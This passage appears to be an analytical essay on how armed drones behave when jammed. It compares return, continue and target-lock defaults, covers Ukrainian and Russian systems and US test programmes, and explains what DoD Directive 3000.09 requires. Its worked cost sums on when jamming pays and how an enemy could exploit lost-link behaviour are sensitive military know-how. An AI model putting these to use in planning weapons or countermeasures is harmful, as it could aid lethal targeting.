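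The first half of Oktenli's reply is only partly convincing. A cautious default may attract little extra jamming where an army already jams a whole sector, but the argument about fail-safes concerns jamming that the enemy would not otherwise have done. Full permission can also defeat the jammer's purpose without improving the evidence. In the worked example, a drone that continued alone still destroyed the gun half the time. The reason to withhold permission is the harm it does in the other cases, and Oktenli's reply would have been stronger if he had based it on that harm.

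A jammed drone can at least hold its position and keep observing, but if it needs a person's approval to strike, it cannot attack while the jamming lasts. An enemy can therefore shield a gun from that drone by keeping a jammer running beside the gun.

Scouting can deter jamming, as "continue" did, without any drone attacking unsupervised. Suppose the jammed quadcopter flies out of the interference and reports the gun's position, as in Corbett's scenario, and artillery then destroys the gun in four cases out of ten. Jamming lowers the enemy's expected loss from 8 to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.4. This saves the enemy 3.6, which is less than jamming's cost of 4, so it leaves the jammer off.

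If artillery succeeds only three times in ten, jamming is worthwhile again. The attacker still expects 0.9 × (3 + 1) + 0.1 × 8 = 4.4 per drone, compared with 1.7 if its drones simply go home. If jamming costs 2 per drone, artillery would have to succeed almost six times in ten to deter jamming. These sums leave out the price of the shells and the danger to people near the gun. They also assume that guns are in range and the target hasn't moved. An army without artillery, or one hunting vehicles that keep moving, would gain much less.

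Oktenli also allows an exception that could remove the sanctuary. He suggests that some types of target might remain open to attack if several independent onboard sensors support the identification, while others require fresh confirmation from outside. Jamming would no longer prevent strikes on the first group, but the drone would be attacking without contact. The strike is easier to justify if a person had already marked the particular target. If the drone may attack anything of an approved type, graded permissions let it choose targets, though within limits. It is unclear from the proposal which of these he means.

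### Tests of graded permissions

There appears to be no published field test of graded permissions on an armed drone, and Oktenli's evidence comes from simulation. His technical report, *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* (2026), describes 350 simulated runs across seven kinds of fault. It leaves hardware validation to a later version because assembly was still in progress in March. A drone version has gone through 250 simulated runs in a web browser, with problems including spoofed GPS and lost radio contact. *Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments* (Oktenli, 2026) reports that it changed permission levels in about 150 milliseconds of simulated time, but this doesn't measure how fast a real drone would react.

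The most impressive figure comes from *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, a research summary that Oktenli prepared for DARPA. He reports that graded permissions led to unsafe actions in 3.4 per cent of cases in the rover simulations, compared with 42.3 per cent for a simple threshold and 18.7 per cent for an older switching method. He defines an unsafe action as a command that exceeds the speed or turning limits for the current permission level. A system built to enforce those limits should score well on this measure, which does not cover hitting the wrong target.

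According to the same document, no fielded system continuously adjusts its permissions to the quality of its evidence, and nobody has published such data from a physical vehicle under attack. Oktenli proposes 75 runs with the real rover and would reject his simulation model if unsafe actions were more than three times as common as it predicts.

*Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) describes civil drones that share their intended movements by radio to avoid collisions. They reject messages that fail security checks but can still give some weight to genuine messages that are old or incomplete, while becoming more cautious and relying less on other drones' stated plans. This is close to Oktenli's principle of withdrawing only what the evidence no longer supports. The comparison is only partial, because too much caution makes a civil drone late but lets the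 gun keep firing when the drone is armed. Nobody has measured how many strikes would be lost to slow recovery or how many wrongful attacks it would prevent.

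## What drones in use do when they are jammed

Armies at war mostly use something simpler than graded permissions. On many Ukrainian attack drones, a person marks a target and the drone finishes the attack if the link then fails. A few drones choose targets without a person, while others abandon the attack when they lose contact. Jamming is only one reason for these designs.

### Target lock on one-way attack drones

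With target lock, onboard software follows the marked object from one camera frame to the next and steers the drone towards it. The TFL-1, a guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, works this way. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes the company's module for FPV drones. One program tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as it moves. The module costs $50 to $100.

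Bondar reports that recognition software could once lock on to a target from about 300 metres, but now does so from an average of one kilometre in combat and two in good conditions. With the older software, an operator had to lock on at the very edge of the jammed area, because a typical front-line jammer also reaches about 300 metres. After locking on from one kilometre, the quadcopter in the earlier example flies for another 35 to 40 seconds with a working link, during which the operator can still call off the attack. It then flies the last 10 to 15 seconds without the link. Target lock doesn't help if a longer-range jammer cuts the link before the operator has found a target.

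The VGI-9, another widely used Ukrainian guidance system, has a separate cruise control mode for that problem. A pilot who sees the signal deteriorate can switch it on, and the drone then holds its height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. This is a fail-operational default that allows the drone only to keep flying, although CSIS calls it a fail-safe because it keeps the drone from crashing.

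In August 2026 Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, told Business Insider that many Ukrainian drones use target lock. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's account of the interview, he called it very useful because crews often lose the signal before impact. He blamed both Russian jamming and the way many drones are built. For example, the Hornet, a medium-range strike drone made by Perennial Autonomy, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive or sharp manoeuvre can break that connection even without jamming.

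Zhluktenko added that all the systems now on the battlefield largely keep a person in the loop. This seems to mean that a person chooses the target. It can't mean that a person can stop every attack, because target lock is meant to complete attacks that nobody can stop any longer.

George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War describes the Hornet differently. In *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a FRANCE 24 report carried by Modern Ghana, he says that it can recognise a Russian lorry or armoured vehicle and select its own target without a connection to the pilot. Both men could be right, since Barros describes what the drone can do and Zhluktenko describes how units use it. Zhluktenko is closer to the crews, though he also serves in an army that wants to be seen keeping people in control. Neither account is enough to establish what a Hornet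 does if it loses its link before anyone has marked a target.

Descriptions of the LITAVR, a drone from the Ukrainian company F-Drones, leave a similar gap. Ukraine's defence ministry says that the guidance system identifies the target and steers the drone until impact, while the operator controls only the speed. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reports that somebody selects the target beforehand, but the ministry's statement, as quoted by UNIAN, doesn't include that condition. The operator needs a link to control the speed, so the ministry is describing normal operation, not a jammed drone.

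Some makers of one-way drones have chosen the opposite default. The Blaze, an interceptor from the Latvian company Origin Robotics, locks onto an incoming drone by itself, but a person must confirm the attack, and the Blaze self-destructs if its link breaks. UNIAN reports that the company supplies Ukraine. An interceptor usually flies over the people it is defending and shares the sky with friendly aircraft, so an unsupervised attack is more dangerous to its own side. Its default is probably also harder to exploit than an attack drone's. An enemy can leave a jammer beside a gun that an attack drone might target, but has to jam an interceptor over defended territory, perhaps with a jammer on the drone it is chasing.

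### Hit rates with and without onboard guidance

According to CSIS, onboard guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent. The study describes this as a three- to fourfold increase, although the two ranges allow for anything between 3.5 and eight times. The rates come from Bondar's interviews, in which people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that the numbers were correct, and nobody seems to have measured them in a controlled trial. Soldiers who use the drones every week may well know roughly how often they hit, but companies that sell guidance benefit from a high figure.

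The improvement from target lock also depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told Bondar that missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. For those pilots, a rate of 70 to 80 per cent would be 1.4 to 2.7 times their usual rate. Target lock therefore helps partly by giving an average pilot the accuracy of a very good one, which would be valuable even without jammers.

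Bondar attributes the low success rate to pilot error, jamming, terrain that blocks the signal, and moving targets, but her figures don't separate these causes. A proper test of target lock as an answer to jamming would compare drones with and without it against the same targets under the same interference. It would also need a strict definition of a hit, because the operators in her study count a strike within a "reasonable radius" as a hit, so a tank they expect to hit may survive because the drone misses its weakest part.

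A crew that loses its video to jamming can't see whether the drone struck. Dmytro Vovchuk of NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company that had sold more than 15,000 units of its targeting software by 2024, told Reuters in a report carried by The Christian Science Monitor that strikes could not always be confirmed visually. Some units send another drone to check. CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes a strike by Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade about 20 kilometres from the launch point. The drone's link was unreliable, but it stayed locked on its target, and other drones confirmed the hit.

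In another recording, which Russian troops intercepted, a Ukrainian FPV drone locked onto a target and continued after losing its signal, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*. Such cases show that target lock works under real conditions, but they don't show how often it works, because neither army has much reason to publish footage of a drone that locked onto the wrong object.

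If a locked drone really hit seven times in ten without its operator, jamming it would be almost pointless. In the worked example, jamming it would save the enemy only 0.9 × (8 − 7) = 0.9, less than even the lower jamming cost of 2. But this holds only once the operator has marked the target, so the enemy's best response to target lock may be to jam further out, with directional antennas or jammers along the approach, rather than to jam less.

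### How far onboard programming has spread

In a *Foreign Affairs* essay reposted by QOSHE, the retired American general David Petraeus and his co-author, Flanagan, make the broadest claim about jammed drones, which is that drones on both sides increasingly fall back on onboard programming. They also write that Ukrainian crews routinely launch drones expecting to lose the link within minutes.

Petraeus and Flanagan's main example doesn't support this. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with ground vehicles and drones and no infantry. People controlled all the machines remotely, and they say the brigade lost none to jamming, thanks to careful planning and disciplined communications. If so, the attack instead suggests that a well-prepared army can keep its links working, at least for one operation.

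Other evidence is consistent with the trend they describe. Russia and Ukraine have focused on machine vision for drones since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* reports that Ukraine had introduced dozens of lock-on systems, some of them in thousands of drones. In 2025 the institute found that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. A year later Zhluktenko spoke of many drones with target lock.

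The size of the trend is much less certain. The Kyiv Independent describes AI as "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones, mostly in the form of target lock, while Petraeus and Flanagan estimate that only thousands of drones among millions have AI-assisted targeting. They may be counting different things. Most lock-on systems use fairly simple machine vision, according to the Kyiv Independent, and a stricter count of AI drones might exclude them. The spread of fibre-optic drones is a trend in the other direction.

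The phrase "onboard programming" is too broad to be much use to a designer because it doesn't separate the three levels of authority. Petraeus and Flanagan are probably right that more drones now hold their course or finish an attack on a marked target without contact with an operator. They give little evidence that drones that search for targets are widely used, and they say that autonomy from launch exists only in an early form.

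### Operation Spiderweb

In June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian air bases with small drones smuggled close to them in lorries. Ukraine says the drones hit 41 aircraft. Janes, a defence publisher, quotes an SBU statement that some drones lost their signal in flight and switched to AI to carry out the mission along a planned route, and that the warhead went off automatically when the drone reached its designated target.

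The statement combines two abilities that need separate evidence. Following a planned route without a signal is fairly ordinary. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) says the drones used ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, which let them continue along their routes when the pilots temporarily lost contact. Janes thinks the operators probably took manual control again near the aircraft.

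Striking without a signal is harder, though here too people seem to have chosen the targets. According to UNN, SBU head Vasyl Maliuk said that each operator had a particular aircraft assigned in advance and a model of the surrounding terrain. Chatham House mentions reports that the SBU had trained software on old Russian aircraft in museums so that the drones would hit weak points. If so, a drone that lost contact would have been completing an attack on an aircraft that a person had already chosen. According to UNIAN's summary, the warheads activated when the drones detected targets, which would give the software a larger role, but the SBU's own words, quoted by Janes, refer to a specifically designated target.

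The SBU spoke only of "some" drones, so the statement doesn't show how much of the damage came from drones without a signal. The targets were also unusually easy. A parked bomber is large, stays still, appears on satellite photographs and rarely has civilians beside it, none of which is true of a supply lorry on a public road. Programming these drones to return had little point, because their launch vehicles were deep inside Russia and the operators were elsewhere. Spiderweb is good evidence that fail-operational drones can be useful, but its planners had no attractive fail-safe alternative.

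### The Russian Molniya without an antenna

In July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist advising Ukraine's defence minister, reported that a Russian Molniya drone with no control antenna had struck a Ukrainian facility. It carried only a camera and a computer, a setup he had previously seen only on the V2U, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. He took this as a sign that navigation, target identification and attack would all become autonomous.

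A missing antenna alone is weak evidence of this, and what was inside the drones matters more. Russia also flies Molniyas by fibre-optic cable, and a drone that flies to preset coordinates needs no control antenna either. Gazeta.ru's *Новый российский дрон «Молния» показали на фото* (2026) describes a picture of a Molniya without antennas, published by a Russian Telegram channel. But a Ukrainian drone had filmed it, and the channel inferred the Molniya's autonomy from the missing antennas, so the picture isn't separate Russian confirmation.

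*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a *New York Times* report, describes what Ukrainian investigators found after attacks on the city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July, a Molniya drone heading for a petrol station crashed into a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officials say people had programmed the drone to fly to the station, but it chose its exact target itself once it was near, most likely propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.

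The wreckage from these attacks contained Jetson Orin minicomputers, which the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Because the memory was not encrypted, the investigators could see pictures of the terrain stored for navigation. They say they also found code showing which kinds of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack.

It is fairly clear that these Molniyas flew without an operator. They likely also selected their own targets, but outsiders have less evidence for that. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs what they were. Bondar, whom Kramer interviewed, called the module the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. But a Jetson can also run camera navigation for a drone that doesn't choose its own targets, so the claim about target selection depends on the code. The descriptions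 of that code come from Ukrainian officials and experts, and Meduza points out that the *Times* article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

Kramer calls the drone fully autonomous, but under the American definitions that is less clear. It seems to have been choosing within a target that people had selected, like the semi-autonomous drone that picks one vehicle from a column. It would clearly be autonomous if it could also have attacked a propane tank it noticed elsewhere on the way, but the accounts of its code don't settle whether it could. People died although the drone never reached the station, which shows that choosing the right destination gives people nearby little protection.

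A drone with no command link has no lost-link behaviour for an enemy to exploit. It is also harder to notice, as Beskrestnov warned, because radio detectors pick up nothing. Ukrainian units have had to stop these drones physically. sUAS News' *Ukraine's Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped "Molniya" Drones for the First Time* (2026) reports that they did so with interceptor drones in late June. That raises the cost of defence, as the argument for fail-operational drones implies, but there is no sign that the Molniya has made Ukraine jam less.

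Ukraine has run similar tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told the *Times* that Ukraine was trying out systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently, and Meduza reports no known deaths from them. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, claims that in a single test near Bakhmut about two years earlier, a Ukrainian manufacturer sent ten quadcopters towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports his claim and notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine doesn't field weapons that choose and attack targets without a person.

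Target lock and target search use some of the same equipment, so it is easy to move from one to the other. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, sells a module that detects possible targets from a kilometre away, and its categories include infantry, tanks and civilian cars. An operator can use it to help find a target to mark. According to CSIS, the company is also developing a drone that flies to a zone, then finds and attacks targets there without communication.

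### Reusable drones and American test programmes

Operators risk more when a reusable drone continues its mission under jamming than when a single-use drone does. The clearest wartime example of a reusable drone that continues is the V-BAT, a reconnaissance aircraft from the American company Shield AI. It first flew in Ukraine in 2024 with radios that changed frequency to avoid jamming. Later that year, Shield AI added software that estimates the aircraft's position without GPS and tested it against seven powerful jammers at once. On a later mission, a V-BAT flew 95 kilometres into contested territory, found a Russian air defence battery and sent back its coordinates, and a rocket strike hit the battery.

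This resembles the scouting Corbett proposed for jammed drones, except that the V-BAT could still transmit its findings instead of having to fly back with them. CSIS got the details from the company, whose engineers supported the mission, and one successful flight is little evidence of reliability. But Ukraine then ordered more than 200 of the aircraft, so its army evidently thought they performed well enough to buy.

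DARPA's CODE programme, whose trials let aircraft engage simulated targets without communications, also planned for poor links. Scharre told Atherton that CODE's developers could count on at most 50 kilobits per second back to a human commander, about the speed of a 1990s telephone modem. That is enough to send a low-resolution snapshot of roughly 12 kilobytes every two seconds. A person could use such pictures to approve or reject an attack on a parked vehicle, though the quadcopter in the earlier example would fly 40 metres between pictures. Snapshots need far less capacity than live video, and a slow link can usually tolerate more noise than a fast one, so sending less data is another way to keep a person involved under jamming.

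The US Air Force's Golden Horde programme tested bombs that could change their targets in flight. It added a processor, a seeker that finds GPS jammers, and a radio that links the bombs to each other to Small Diameter Bombs, which are unpowered and can glide more than 75 kilometres. People load a "playbook" of permitted options before the flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

In the first test, on 15 December 2020, two bombs detected a jammer. Their stored rules of engagement ranked other targets higher, so the bombs jointly selected the two most important ones. But the wrong software had been loaded, so the new coordinates did not reach the navigation system, and both bombs came down on what the Air Force called a "fail-safe target location", according to FlightGlobal. In Inside Defense's account, the jammers were the higher-priority targets. In both accounts, the software error,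 not jamming, triggered the fail-safe.

The test shows what a fail-safe can mean for a weapon that can't return, hover or wait. A falling bomb has to land somewhere, so planners can only choose where. Choosing empty ground ends the attack, but choosing the original target lets it continue, which makes the default fail-operational even if it is called "fail-safe". The published descriptions of the test don't make clear which kind of place was chosen.

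The later tests went better. The Air Force released four bombs on 19 February 2021, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* called that flight a success. On 25 May two F-16s released six bombs at the same time, and the test met all three of its objectives, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021). For an enemy with a jammer, the most relevant part of the bomb is perhaps the seeker, which lets it home in on GPS jamming.

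The same choice arises with collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed jets that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside its crewed fighters. They cost millions of dollars each and are meant to come back, so returning is an attractive option when contact fails. They may also be within a few kilometres of a fighter whose pilot can take over, which leaves a much shorter link to protect than that of a drone whose crew is far behind the front. An enemy would gain more by reliably sending such an aircraft home than by turning back a cheap quadcopter, but would also gain more by tricking it into attacking the wrong target.

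### Reasons besides jamming

Jamming was clearly a major reason target lock spread. The two armies turned to machine vision in 2023, when they were also beginning to compete over radio frequencies. The War Zone's *Automated terminal attack capability appears to be making its way* links early signs of the technology on Ukrainian FPV drones to the small jammers that soldiers had started to mount on vehicles. Ukraine's long-range drones face a belt of electronic warfare systems about 60 kilometres deep along the border.

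The War Zone considers target lock just as important when a drone loses its signal without any enemy action. As an attacking drone descends, hills, trees or the curve of the Earth block its signal. On perfectly flat ground, a crew with an antenna five metres above the ground can reach a drone flying at 100 metres from about 50 kilometres away, but a drone at five metres from only about 18 kilometres. The Khartiia Brigade's drone, 20 kilometres out, could therefore have lost its link just before impact even without Russian jamming.

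Ukraine also wants to strike further away. The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* describes attacks on lorries, fuel tankers and trains up to 150 miles (240 kilometres) behind the front. Nine of the 13 Hornet strikes that FRANCE 24 examined were more than 80 kilometres behind the front. But distance alone doesn't force designers to remove the operator. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that attacks oil refineries, flies much of its route by itself, though people mostly steer its final approach. According to one operator, people have steered it to a target more than 1,250 kilometres away. Ukrainian officials declined to tell Bondar how they maintain the link to the drone.

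Pilots are another constraint. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds, in which a lorry driving at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres, so the pilot has to guess where it will be. An onboard tracker can follow it almost immediately. Soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in half an hour to a day, which matters to an army that is short of people and whose drone pilots have become prime targets. The Ukrainian defence ministry said in June that one company had automated 95 per cent of an interceptor's work, leaving a person to choose the target and order the attack. Companies hope that one operator will eventually manage many drones at once.

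Guidance may also save money. Bondar's interviewees said that a guided drone mission often takes one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures shouldn't count as separate evidence, because they roughly follow from the hit rates. A drone that succeeds 12 per cent of the time needs just over eight attempts on average, and one that succeeds 75 per cent of the time needs 1.3. But even if the saving is only half as large, a module costing $100 or less would pay for itself very quickly. The Fourth Law is also developing a version that drops a bomb and hands control back to the pilot, so that the crew can keep the drone.

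So designers would have had good reasons to add target lock even if nobody had jammed their drones on purpose. Zhluktenko and Bondar's interviewees give reasons that also fit the simpler argument that links are fragile. A cheap FPV drone usually just crashes when jammed, so a designer who adds target lock to one hasn't abandoned a fail-safe.

The full argument would have much better support if there were a known case of an army switching a drone from "return" to "continue" because its enemy kept turning it back. The nearest case comes from the Ukrainian officer "Secret", who saw some jammed Russian drones fly on while others turned back. If Russia changed the first group after seeing what happened to the second, this would be an example. But he didn't say why the two groups behaved differently, and the drones that flew on may have been newer models with better navigation.

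## What rules require when a weapon loses contact

An army that wants its drones to carry on when jammed also has to follow its government's rules. The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which defines semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The first version, from 2012, had a sentence about what a weapon may attack after it loses contact. The 2023 version that replaced it omits that sentence but still limits what a jammed drone may do.

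### The 2012 rule on lost communications

The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapon systems set a design rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If communications were lost or degraded, the weapon was not to attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

The rule only barred a drone that had lost contact from attacking targets its operator had not already selected. If the operator of the quadcopter in the earlier example had marked the enemy gun before the jammer cut the link, the drone could fly on and destroy it. If the operator had not selected a target, the drone could follow its route, take pictures or go home, but it could not attack. The rule did not favour returning over landing, waiting or self-destructing.

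An operator can also select a target without marking it in the drone's camera picture. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers munitions that lock on after launch, as long as their crews use tactics that maximise the chance that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. A crew could therefore choose the gun from a reconnaissance photograph and let the drone fly through the jamming and lock on when it arrives. But if a tractor has since parked beside the gun, the crew can't tell the drone which to hit. The directive sets no minimum probability for a correct match.

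It is unclear whether the sentence covered one-way attack drones. It applied to weapons on board or integrated with unmanned platforms, and the same paragraph listed munitions separately from platforms. A missile on a Reaper was clearly covered, but a Switchblade could count as a munition rather than a platform. In that case, only the general definition of a semi-autonomous weapon limited what the Switchblade could attack after losing contact.

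Some drones may fall outside the directive. Both versions exclude munitions that an operator guides by hand and give wire-guided weapons as an example. A fibre-optic drone without target lock seems to fit that description, as does a basic FPV drone that its pilot steers all the way to the target.

The 2012 rule also allowed exceptions. A weapon outside the standard policy could go ahead if two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved it before formal development and again before the armed forces put it into use. They could therefore have approved a drone that searched for new targets when jammed.

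### What changed in 2023

The sentence on lost communications is absent from both the official text of the 2023 version and the annotated copy in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023), published 12 days after the new directive took effect. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, commented only on the changes he thought most significant and did not comment on this one. The Pentagon's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), describes the core of the directive as unchanged and attributes the update to new technology, a reorganised department and a different security environment. It gives no reason for dropping the sentence.

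The most likely reason the Department of Defense dropped its rule on lost communications in 2023 is that the rule had become redundant. A semi-autonomous weapon is by definition intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, whether or not its link is working. A drone that starts choosing targets when jammed has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 version exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no such mode. The US military therefore still needs senior approval, before development and again before use, for a drone that searches for targets when jammed.

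The 2023 version is stricter in one respect. The 2012 version let a jammed drone attack a "specific target group" that an operator had selected, but did not define the term. Someone could have argued that all the enemy guns in a valley were such a group, and that a jammed drone could therefore hunt for them. The 2023 definition excludes general types of target, which makes that argument much harder. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the directive.

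This table compares how the two versions apply to a drone that has lost its link. It leaves out the exemptions for defensive weapons. "Standard approval" means the ordinary process for buying weapons.

| What the jammed drone does | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Returns, lands, waits or scouts | standard approval | standard approval |
| Finishes an attack on a target that an operator selected | standard approval | standard approval |
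| Picks one tank from a formation that an operator selected | standard approval | standard approval |
| Searches for any gun of a certain type | senior approval, though "target group" had no definition | senior approval |

The 2012 sentence may still have been useful to engineers because it required them to design drones not to choose new targets after losing contact, which a tester could check by jamming a drone and watching it. The 2023 definition depends on what the designers intend the weapon to do. If a software fault makes a jammed drone attack something new, nobody intended the attack, so the fault falls under the general duty to minimise failures. That duty is broader, but this case is easier to overlook under it.

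The rules make target lock the easy choice for a designer who expects jamming. Changing a drone's default from "return" to "finish the attack on the marked target" needs no senior review, but changing it to "search for a target" does. A unit in the field can't avoid the review by changing the software itself, because the directive requires combatant commanders, who run American military operations, to prevent such changes unless they are specifically approved.

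The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Scharre calls this an escape clause, and notes that the 2023 version lets any one of the reviewing officials request a waiver, whereas the 2012 wording suggested that all three had to ask. An army losing drones to jammers every day would probably consider its need urgent, so the review may be waived just when the incentive to remove the operator is strongest.

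### Targets that move after an operator selects them

The rules depend on knowing which targets a person has selected, but this can become unclear while the drone is in the air. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm at a particular tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. According to Just Security, such a search would arguably break the link with the original human decision, and would make it unclear who was responsible for an unlawful attack.

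If the tanks scattered at 30 kilometres an hour, they could be up to 10 kilometres from where reconnaissance found them, so the drones might have to search more than 300 square kilometres. The drones could also find tanks from another formation, or vehicles that only look like tanks. An operator with a working link could check what they found and select targets again, but jammed drones have to rely on the old selection. The unclear definition therefore matters most when the drones have lost contact.

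### When a weapon has to stop or ask

Another rule in the 2023 version limits what a jammed drone may do. A weapon should complete its attack within a period and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator, and within any other relevant constraints. If it can't, it has to end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing.

Losing contact does not trigger this duty by itself. Suppose the quadcopter's crew allows it two minutes and a circle of 500 metres around the gun's position. The drone loses its link with 50 seconds still to fly, but it may continue because it can complete the attack within both limits. If the gun's crew then tows the gun 600 metres away, the drone can't complete the attack inside the circle. It would then have to stop or check with its crew, and since jamming prevents it from checking, it has to stop.

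An enemy could exploit this by jamming the drone and moving the gun at the same time. That is harder than leaving a jammer switched on. The gun also can't fire while a lorry is towing it, so the side that launched the drone gets some benefit even if its attack fails.

A commander could also make a working link one of the constraints, which would force the drone to stop as soon as it lost contact. The commander might require this for a gun beside a village but not for one in an empty field. Under this reading, the directive lets mission planners choose between fail-safe and fail-operational defaults, at least for targets that a person has selected.

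The 2012 version imposed a similar duty but mentioned only time. Scharre concludes from the added wording that the department cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and area. The directive sets no maximum for either, so a weapon like the radar-hunting Harpy could comply if its commander intended it to search for hours. Scharre also points out that the required measures no longer have to "ensure" that weapons meet these standards, only to provide "sufficient confidence" that they do.

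None of this requires an operator to stay in control throughout an attack. The directive's central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, the United States said at the United Nations in 2016 that the standard was deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgement depends on the environment. An operator who chose an isolated gun as the target a minute before losing contact may have exercised enough judgement for the attack to continue, but might need to watch until impact if the gun were in a town.

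### What it means to minimise failure

The Department of Defense's glossary lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and degraded communications among the possible causes of a weapon's failure. Designers have to minimise the probability and consequences of failure, so they must consider what a drone does when an enemy jams it, even though the sentence that specifically addressed this has been removed.

The 2023 version requires designers to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable rate while keeping the weapon able to carry out its mission. This duty therefore does not mean that every jammed drone should give up its attack, even though that would remove the risk of hitting the wrong target.

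This removes one argument for a fail-safe default, but it does not require designers to choose the opposite. In the earlier worked example, once the enemy jammed every drone, "continue" did better than "return" if fewer than 4 per cent of the drones that lost contact made a wrongful attack. The glossary permits weighing successful attacks against mistakes in this way, but it doesn't specify how many successful attacks would justify one mistake, or what rate of mistakes is acceptable.

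The directive has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Scharre expects this to help determine how safe an autonomous weapon must be before the department approves it. To be useful for jammed drones, a threshold would have to cover how they perform without a communications link.

### Supervision that depends on a link

The directive also exempts from senior review some defensive weapons that choose their own targets, such as a gun that automatically shoots down missiles approaching a base. An operator must supervise such a weapon and be able to stop it before it does unacceptable damage, and it may attack only equipment, not people.

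The 2012 version of this exemption covered the defence of crewed bases and vehicles. According to Scharre, the weapon had to be in the same place as the people it protected, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version also exempts networked weapons located away from the base they protect, and weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

The newer exemptions make supervision more dependent on communications. If an enemy jams the network, the operator can no longer stop a distant weapon, but the weapon may still be able to choose and attack targets. The directive doesn't specify whether a weapon that has lost contact still counts as supervised or has to stop firing.

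If the weapon keeps firing after it loses contact, jamming removes the supervision that justified the exemption. If it stops, an enemy can jam it first and then send the missiles. Stopping would be more dangerous for a weapon that defends a base than for an attack drone, because the enemy could hit the base during the pause. Missile defence is probably the strongest case for letting a weapon keep choosing targets without contact, since an incoming missile is easier to recognise than a gun among farm machinery. Even so, recognising a missile isn't always easy. In 2003, a Patriot system mistook a British Tornado jet for one.

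### Testing against an enemy who adapts

Both versions of the directive require realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. The 2023 version specifies that these adversaries should take realistic and practicable countermeasures. Such a test would almost have to include jamming, because it is cheap, common and on the directive's list of causes of failure. The department's Manual 5000.101 covers operational testing of autonomous systems and those that use AI.

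A test of this kind could miss the weakness in a fail-safe drone. The directive requires weapons to function as anticipated, and a drone that flies home whenever it is jammed meets that requirement. To reveal the problem, testers would have to measure how often the drone completes its mission, and let the people playing the enemy learn how it responds to jamming and jam it repeatedly. The directive partly supports this, because senior reviewers have to see plans for testing effectiveness under realistic conditions, including enemy action. But a semi-autonomous drone doesn't go through the senior review. Its own service has to test it, and the department's director of operational testing evaluates only weapons that the director oversees.

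Testing requirements also make it harder for an army to keep its drones unpredictable by varying what they do when jammed. The Department of Defense's director of operational testing can require additional tests for every new or revised operating state. If a drone has four possible responses to jamming and four to losing satellite navigation, testers might have to examine 16 combinations. But the directive also requires tests to confirm that AI systems can be reprogrammed quickly, which would help an army replace a response that its enemy had learned to exploit.

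The department must also hold a new senior review when it modifies an autonomous weapon it has already approved and expects enemy countermeasures that differ substantially from those in the earlier review. For example, if reviewers had approved a drone for areas with little jamming, they would have to review a version meant for areas where jamming is constant. The review would take time, and according to Ukrainian accounts, both armies in Ukraine keep changing the frequencies they use.

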